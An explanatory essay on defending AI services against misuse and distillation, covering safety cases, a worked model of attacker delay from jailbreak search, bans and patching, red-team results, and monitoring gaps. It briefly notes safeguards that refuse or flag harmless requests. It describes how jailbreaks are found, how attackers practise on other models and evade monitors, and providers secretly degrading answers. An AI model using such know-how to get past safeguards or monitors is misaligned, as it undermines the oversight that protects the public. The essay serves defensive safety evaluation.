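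Chinese companies may already be prepared for countermeasures. The agencies report that these companies use sophisticated quality checks to detect them. Reinforcement learning after distillation could also undo part of the damage that countermeasures cause.

Secretly giving worse answers would also mislead anyone the provider wrongly suspects, as the hidden restrictions in Claude Fable 5 could have done. Anthropic expected those restrictions to affect about 0.03% of traffic, according to its announcement as quoted by Willison (2026). Its measures against distillation were visible to users even while the other restrictions were hidden. A provider that followed the agencies' advice would be adopting a practice that Anthropic gave up within days.

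### How much the copies owe to the originals

The agencies name Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI in addition to the three companies Anthropic named, and describe distillation as the "core" of all six companies' development strategy. They infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. The scale is good evidence that the companies valued the data, since running thousands of fraudulent accounts takes effort, but it does not show how much worse their models would have been without the data.

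Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, a newsletter post written after the February accusations, treats the size of this benefit as the central question. The benefit can't be judged by volume alone. If MiniMax's 13 million exchanges averaged 1,000 tokens each, they would total 13 billion tokens, about 0.1% of a training set of ten trillion. But developers teach skills such as reasoning and tool use in later stages with far less data, and 13 billion tokens would be a lot for those stages.

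Nie and colleagues showed with a small mathematics model that distillation can transfer a skill efficiently. OpenAI's experiment compared two kinds of copy, so it doesn't show how far a student model would have got without a teacher model. Neither experiment measures what DeepSeek or Moonshot gained.

Some of the government's details are also doubtful. The agencies list the models they say DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. The list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, after that period and months after R1's release. DeepSeek may have used GPT-5 for a later version, but the advisory does not explain this.

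The companies making these accusations have interests of their own. Anthropic argues that distillation makes Chinese AI progress look more independent than it is, and that it strengthens the case for export controls on chips. OpenAI also supports tighter controls and wants laws to punish foreign copying.

The new defenses could provide better evidence of how much these companies depend on distillation. If it is the core of their work, their progress should slow noticeably after a 90 to 99% cut in their supply of Claude's outputs. But if their progress continues, outsiders won't be able to tell whether distillation wasn't central or the companies replaced Claude with Gemini 4.

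### Whether copying is wrong

In Senate testimony in April, the AI policy researcher Toner (2026) said that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all considered the campaigns a breach of their terms of service. That same month, a White House memo quoted by ASIS International, an association of security professionals, accused China of using tens of thousands of proxy accounts to exploit American expertise.

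Interconnects' *The distillation panic* argues that distillation is standard in the industry and that using closed APIs for it has always been a grey area. Its author's team trained the Olmo models partly on the outputs of closed models, and Nvidia's latest Nemotron models draw heavily on Chinese models. When OpenAI's lawyer asked Elon Musk in court whether xAI had distilled OpenAI's technology, he began by saying that AI companies generally do this.

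Another objection is that the accusers did much the same to others. *Distilling the arguments down*, an essay on AI and copyright, compares their complaints with those of authors and publishers, whose work AI companies used without permission to build competing products. In early 2025, this comparison brought OpenAI and others so much ridicule that they toned down their complaints about DeepSeek.

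The comparison is fair when it comes to learning from someone else's work. But it does not excuse fraudulent accounts, which deceive the provider whatever the customer does with the answers. It also does not address the safety argument, which is that a copier has little reason to keep the original model's refusals in the training data, so the copy may have the same dangerous skills but not refuse harmful requests.

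The accusers' rules also cover much more than large campaigns. OpenAI's November policies forbid customers from using its models to create training data for a substitute, or to grade, rank or select such data, even if the customer doesn't train the substitute. A start-up that uses GPT-6.2 to grade its own model's answers could break this rule with a single account and a few hundred requests. Its traffic might look the same to a monitor as that of a university researcher who grades answers for a study.

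## Judge whether the defences together are enough

To decide whether its service is safe enough to run, a provider has to estimate how much harm attackers would do despite all the defences, and compare that estimate with the most harm it will accept. It can't decide this from refusal rates, the speed of account bans and the number of false alarms alone.

In several older industries, companies set out this kind of reasoning in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause significant harm in a particular setting. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) wrote one for a hypothetical AI assistant in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*. They assume the attacker is a novice who has less than $30,000 and spends more than two weeks trying to use the assistant to cause large-scale harm.

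### From red-team time to a curve

Experts first write a set of requests that such an attacker would need answered. Red-teamers then try to get the answers from the protected assistant, in any order. For each red-teamer, the developer plots the number of requests answered against the time spent. A partial answer counts in proportion to how useful it is compared with the unprotected model's answer.

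Real bans would disrupt this test, because red-teamers would spend much of their time replacing banned accounts. The developer therefore lets them keep their accounts, tells them when they would have been banned, and adds time to their record. A second red team works out how much time to add by trying to get new accounts past the identity checks.

The patching schedule also has to change for the test. In the example, the developer retrains the model and its classifiers on newly discovered jailbreaks every 24 hours. A novice can use only a few answers a day, so would get only a few from a jailbreak before it was patched. A red-teamer, however, could use it on the whole list of requests in an afternoon. During the test, the developer therefore patches after every three fulfilled requests, or after 24 hours if that comes first.

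### From the curve to expected harm

In this model, safeguards don't change what an attacker can eventually learn. They make it take longer, and some attackers give up.

If an attacker can use Q answers a day, getting r answers from an unprotected model takes r/Q days. Let E(r) be the extra time needed to get past the safeguards for those r answers. Then

chance of success after r/Q + E(r) days with safeguards = chance of success after r/Q days without them

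The expected damage per year is

attackers per year × damage per success × average chance of success

The average covers attackers with different amounts of patience. The developer calculates the damage both with the protected assistant and in a world without the assistant. The difference, called uplift, is the harm the assistant adds, and it has to stay below the developer's threshold.

### A worked example

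Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 people a year start a harmful project that requires 60 answers. They can use three answers a day, so they need 20 days with an unprotected model and 180 days without any model. Half of those still trying give up every 30 days. Anyone who finishes has a 1% chance of causing $1 billion in damage, so each finisher adds $10 million in expected damage. The provider accepts at most $50 million a year in added damage.

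Finding a jailbreak takes 1,000 attempts, and each attacker makes 100 a day. The provider bans an account after five days of searching, and the attacker needs another five days to get a new one. Each jailbreak works for ten days before the provider patches it, so the attacker needs two. The total time is

20 + jailbreaks needed × days of searching for each × (1 + days to replace an account / days to a ban)

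which is 20 + 2 × 10 × 2, or 60 days. A quarter of the attackers persist that long. The other rows change one thing at a time:

| Case | Days needed | Attackers who finish, out of 100 | Added damage per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguards | 20 | 63 | $614 million |
| Starting values | 60 | 25 | $234 million |
| 1,000 attempts a day | 24 | 57 | $559 million |
| 50 attempts a day | 100 | 10 | $84 million |
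| Ban after 20 days | 45 | 35 | $338 million |
| Ban after 1 day | 140 | 4 | $24 million |
| Patch after 20 days | 40 | 40 | $381 million |
| Patch after 5 days | 100 | 10 | $84 million |

Of these changes, only the faster ban brings the damage below $50 million, and it works only because attackers need five days to get a new account. If they could replace an account in half a day, a ban after one day would still leave $299 million in added damage. A provider should therefore measure both the time to a ban and the time to get a new account.

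Improvements can also help much more together than separately. Halving only the attempts per day or only the time to a patch leaves $84 million in added damage, which is too much, so a provider that judged each change separately might reject both. Making both changes raises the total time to 180 days, the same as without the model, so the added damage falls to zero.

The example uses averages, which leave out attackers who find a jailbreak early by luck, so the true damage would be higher. Clymer and colleagues describe their version as a toy model with highly uncertain inputs, though they consider it more useful than no model. They also warn that the method is hard to apply when a few answers are enough to cause great harm. An attacker who needs only one answer needs a jailbreak that works for a few minutes, so a patch the next day comes too late.

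### How quickly the provider has to respond

The developer described by Clymer and colleagues tests the safeguards before release and keeps testing them afterwards. If the estimated risk is on course to exceed the threshold, the developer acts within a month. It restricts access to the assistant if better safeguards aren't ready in time.

To check whether a month is soon enough, they simulated a universal jailbreak suddenly becoming available to every attacker. The risk took three months to pass the threshold, because attackers who had just started still needed a long time to finish. In the worked example, a month would be too slow. Attackers there need only 20 days of unrestricted help, so anyone who started on the day the jailbreak appeared could finish before the fix. A provider should base its deadline for a fix on the fastest plausible project.

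*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) argues that work on safety cases for AI alignment has neglected a central purpose of such cases in other industries, which is to manage risks throughout a system's life. Continued testing also answers part of this criticism. Six months after release, a service may have different users, classifiers and attackers from those considered in a safety case written before release.

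### Hours, chats and queries

The estimate depends heavily on how hard a jailbreak is to find, and the main evidence comes from red teams. In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet protected by Constitutional Classifiers. Over a week, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chats. The system held for five days, but then four participants got detailed answers to all eight questions about chemical weapons, one of them with a fully universal jailbreak.

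The demo was easier than a real attack in two ways. Participants learned from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough, which a real attacker could learn only by trying to follow the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week. On a real service, it could have investigated the accounts with the most flags and fixed the weaknesses it found.

One universal jailbreak is too little evidence for a precise estimate of the rate. If the chance of finding one was the same in every hour, the 95% confidence interval runs from one per 660 hours to one per 146,000 hours. If the 1,000 attempts in the worked example came from a test that found a single jailbreak, the added damage could be anywhere from zero to $518 million a year. A provider that has found only one or two jailbreaks should use a pessimistic figure in its model.

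The number of hours is also uncertain. In an earlier bounty, 183 active participants spent two months attacking a prototype and found no universal jailbreak, though the prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical. Sharma and colleagues estimated the effort at 4,720 hours from usage logs and a survey, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417. They noted that the estimate may be too high because it relied on participants' own reports.

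The hours people spend attacking a model mostly measure how hard it is for a person to think of an attack that works, while automated query counts measure how long a search takes when a program makes small changes and keeps whatever helps. Participants in the demo averaged about 80 chats an hour. At that pace, AISI's 660,000 queries would have taken people about 8,100 hours, compared with 11 hours for a program. A defence can therefore withstand thousands of hours of human effort and still fail within a day against a program.

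The two measures can also rank defenses differently. Cunningham and colleagues found almost the same number of serious weaknesses per query in their exchange classifier and the two-stage version that followed it. But red-teamers found the weaknesses in the two-stage version faster, in 33 hours on average. The only jailbreak that got answers to every question past the exchange classifier took 100 hours to find.

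Anthropic used both kinds of test on Claude Fable 5. According to SC Media, a public bounty of about 100,000 attempts and 1,000 hours produced no universal jailbreak and only two that worked on a specific task. In a separate test, an automated attacker had 400 turns on each cybersecurity task and could go back whenever the safeguards blocked it. It succeeded 5.4% of the time, compared with 56.6% against Opus 4.8. The bounty result alone would not have revealed that an attacker who could go back had any success. However, most of the tasks were simple, and Anthropic had seen no successful jailbreaks on more realistic ones.

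The effort needed to jailbreak a model also varies greatly by subject. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, reported that AISI's team needed about five hours to jailbreak one model on biological misuse but about ten minutes on other harmful topics. A safety case for one subject, such as biology, therefore can't rely on a time measured for another, such as cybersecurity. The team had broken every model it had tested, though the time needed had risen from ten minutes to over seven hours between two models released six months apart. Davies calls time a rough metric.

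Attacks by people and by programs can be compared by cost. The *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, estimates the cost of finding a universal jailbreak for each model and subject by random search, and gives a lower bound where FAR.AI found none. At $50 an hour, the human effort in Anthropic's demo would have cost $185,000, compared with about $330 for AISI's queries. The $330 excludes the researchers' time designing the program, but anyone who reuses the program avoids that expense.

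### How Anthropic argued its case in 2026

In a risk report published in February 2026, Anthropic used a similar argument, without a formula, to defend its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. It expected a non-expert to need dozens of answers over weeks or months, so it worried most about universal jailbreaks that anyone can find online and that leave the model's abilities intact. It had expected such jailbreaks to be available on at most 10–20% of days, and knew of none in at least six months. It judged its models' contribution to catastrophic risk to be "very low but not negligible".

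If an attacker has a working jailbreak on one day in five to ten, the effect depends on how those days are spread out. An attacker who needs 20 days of help has to wait 100 to 200 days if they come singly, but if a year's worth come together, they last 37 to 73 days in a row, which is more than enough. A provider should therefore also track how long each jailbreak keeps working. Anthropic conceded that the jailbreaks it learned of privately had taken longer to fix than it had hoped, but did not say how long.

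Fable 5 is a public example of a time to patch. Anthropic released it on June 9, and the model's *System Card* (2026) concluded that breaking its cybersecurity safeguards was "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". Three days later, the US government imposed export controls after learning that Amazon researchers had got past the safeguards and had the model identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the model for everyone.

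According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a new classifier now blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and in the rest the answer may not be detailed enough to help an attacker. Access returned on July 1, 19 days after the suspension. The suspension prevented anyone from using the technique on Fable 5 by making the model unavailable to customers. The new classifier also flags more harmless coding requests. A safety case that relies on withdrawing a model should account for these drawbacks, because a provider that considers them too serious may hesitate to withdraw a model next time.

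Anthropic argued that the bypass was minor, since much weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. To make such judgements more consistent, Anthropic and its partners have drafted a severity scale that runs from CJS-0 to CJS-4. It scores a jailbreak on four points:

- how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many different tasks it works on
- how little effort it takes to turn into an attack
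- how easily an attacker can obtain it

A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools gets CJS-0 whatever its other scores. Otherwise, the four scores together set a minimum level, which reviewers can raise but not lower. A provider could use the level to set a deadline for each patch.

Comparing a jailbreak with existing tools can understate the risk, because those tools include other companies' models. If every provider subtracts the help that attackers could get elsewhere, each may conclude that it adds almost no risk, even if the industry as a whole adds a great deal. In its February report, Anthropic therefore also considered the total risk if every developer had similar models and practices, and reached the same conclusion.

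### Look for evidence that an assumption has failed

The estimate is wrong if the red team is weaker than the attackers. Clymer and colleagues recommend hiring skilled red-teamers, paying them for successes and excluding anyone who owns shares in the developer and might profit from an early release. The clearest evidence that the estimate is wrong would be an outsider finding a jailbreak much faster than the red team's curve predicts. A provider could check earlier by secretly weakening a test version and measuring how long the red team takes to notice. Anthropic's bounty pays up to $45,000 for a new universal jailbreak, and the company watches for signs that one is worth more elsewhere. If criminals paid more, the best attackers would have a reason not to report what they found.

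Even an accurate curve becomes useless if attackers don't have to search for a jailbreak. Once someone posts a working one, the 1,000 attempts in the worked example shrink to a few. News of bypasses can spread fast. On June 12, Europa Press' *Vulneran la seguridad de Claude Fable 5 en menos de 48 horas* (2026) reported that a security researcher had got past Claude Fable 5's filters in under 48 hours. Anthropic wrote at the end of June that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for the model. To find shared jailbreaks, providers can search public forums and black markets, and look for unrelated accounts that suddenly start using the same unusual wording. Anthropic also pays outside companies to search private spaces. By February those companies had found no universal jailbreaks, but Anthropic admitted that they might not have got into the right places.

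An attacker who practises on another model may also reach the provider's service with a finished attack and no history of flags. To find these cases, the provider can run a newer classifier over stored answers and look for harmful ones sent to accounts with few or no earlier flags. It can also regularly test its own service with attacks that worked on other models. FAR.AI points out that attackers who fail on one model may look for another with weaker safeguards. A fall in flagged requests could therefore mean that attackers have given up, moved to a competitor or learned to avoid the monitor.

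Monitors tuned on old traffic can miss new kinds of misuse while their flag rate stays the same. The provider should test them on attacks that are newer than their training data, and have people read recent unflagged conversations. A random sample isn't enough if misuse is rare. Finding nothing harmful in 3,000 conversations only rules out a rate above about one in 1,000, so reviewers should also read many that scored just below the flagging threshold. In Clymer and colleagues' example, the developer trains safeguards on red-team queries only when patching a weakness, because safeguards fitted to the red team's methods would look stronger than they are.

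A flag also helps only if someone acts on it. In May 2025, Anthropic planned to use stronger classifiers on stored conversations to find jailbreaks. By February 2026 it had given this lower priority for chemical and biological risks because the results had not been actionable enough, although it later listed offline monitoring among Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, so it does act on some of what it detects, but the report doesn't show how many flags nobody opened. The provider should record the time from each flag to a decision and the share of flags that never get one. It can also run test accounts that break the rules on purpose and measure how long it takes to ban them. In the worked example, a ban on day 20 instead of day five adds $104 million a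 year.

Outsiders can rarely check these figures. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, evidence on how well safeguards work across real uses is limited, and developers differ widely in how much they disclose.

The most basic assumption is that the safeguards are switched on. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's biological weapons classifiers did not run on the contractors' chats from May 2025 until April 2026. The February risk report, published during this period, described regular tests that sent the same prompts through Anthropic's own platform and two cloud services to check that the classifiers blocked the same content, but these tests evidently missed the contractor chats. A security blog's review, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that Anthropic later raised its estimate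 of the chemical and biological risk for the earlier period, though not above "low". A provider can catch this kind of failure by testing every route to the model each day, including internal tools and contractors' accounts, with a request that the classifiers should block, and alerting staff if the model answers it.
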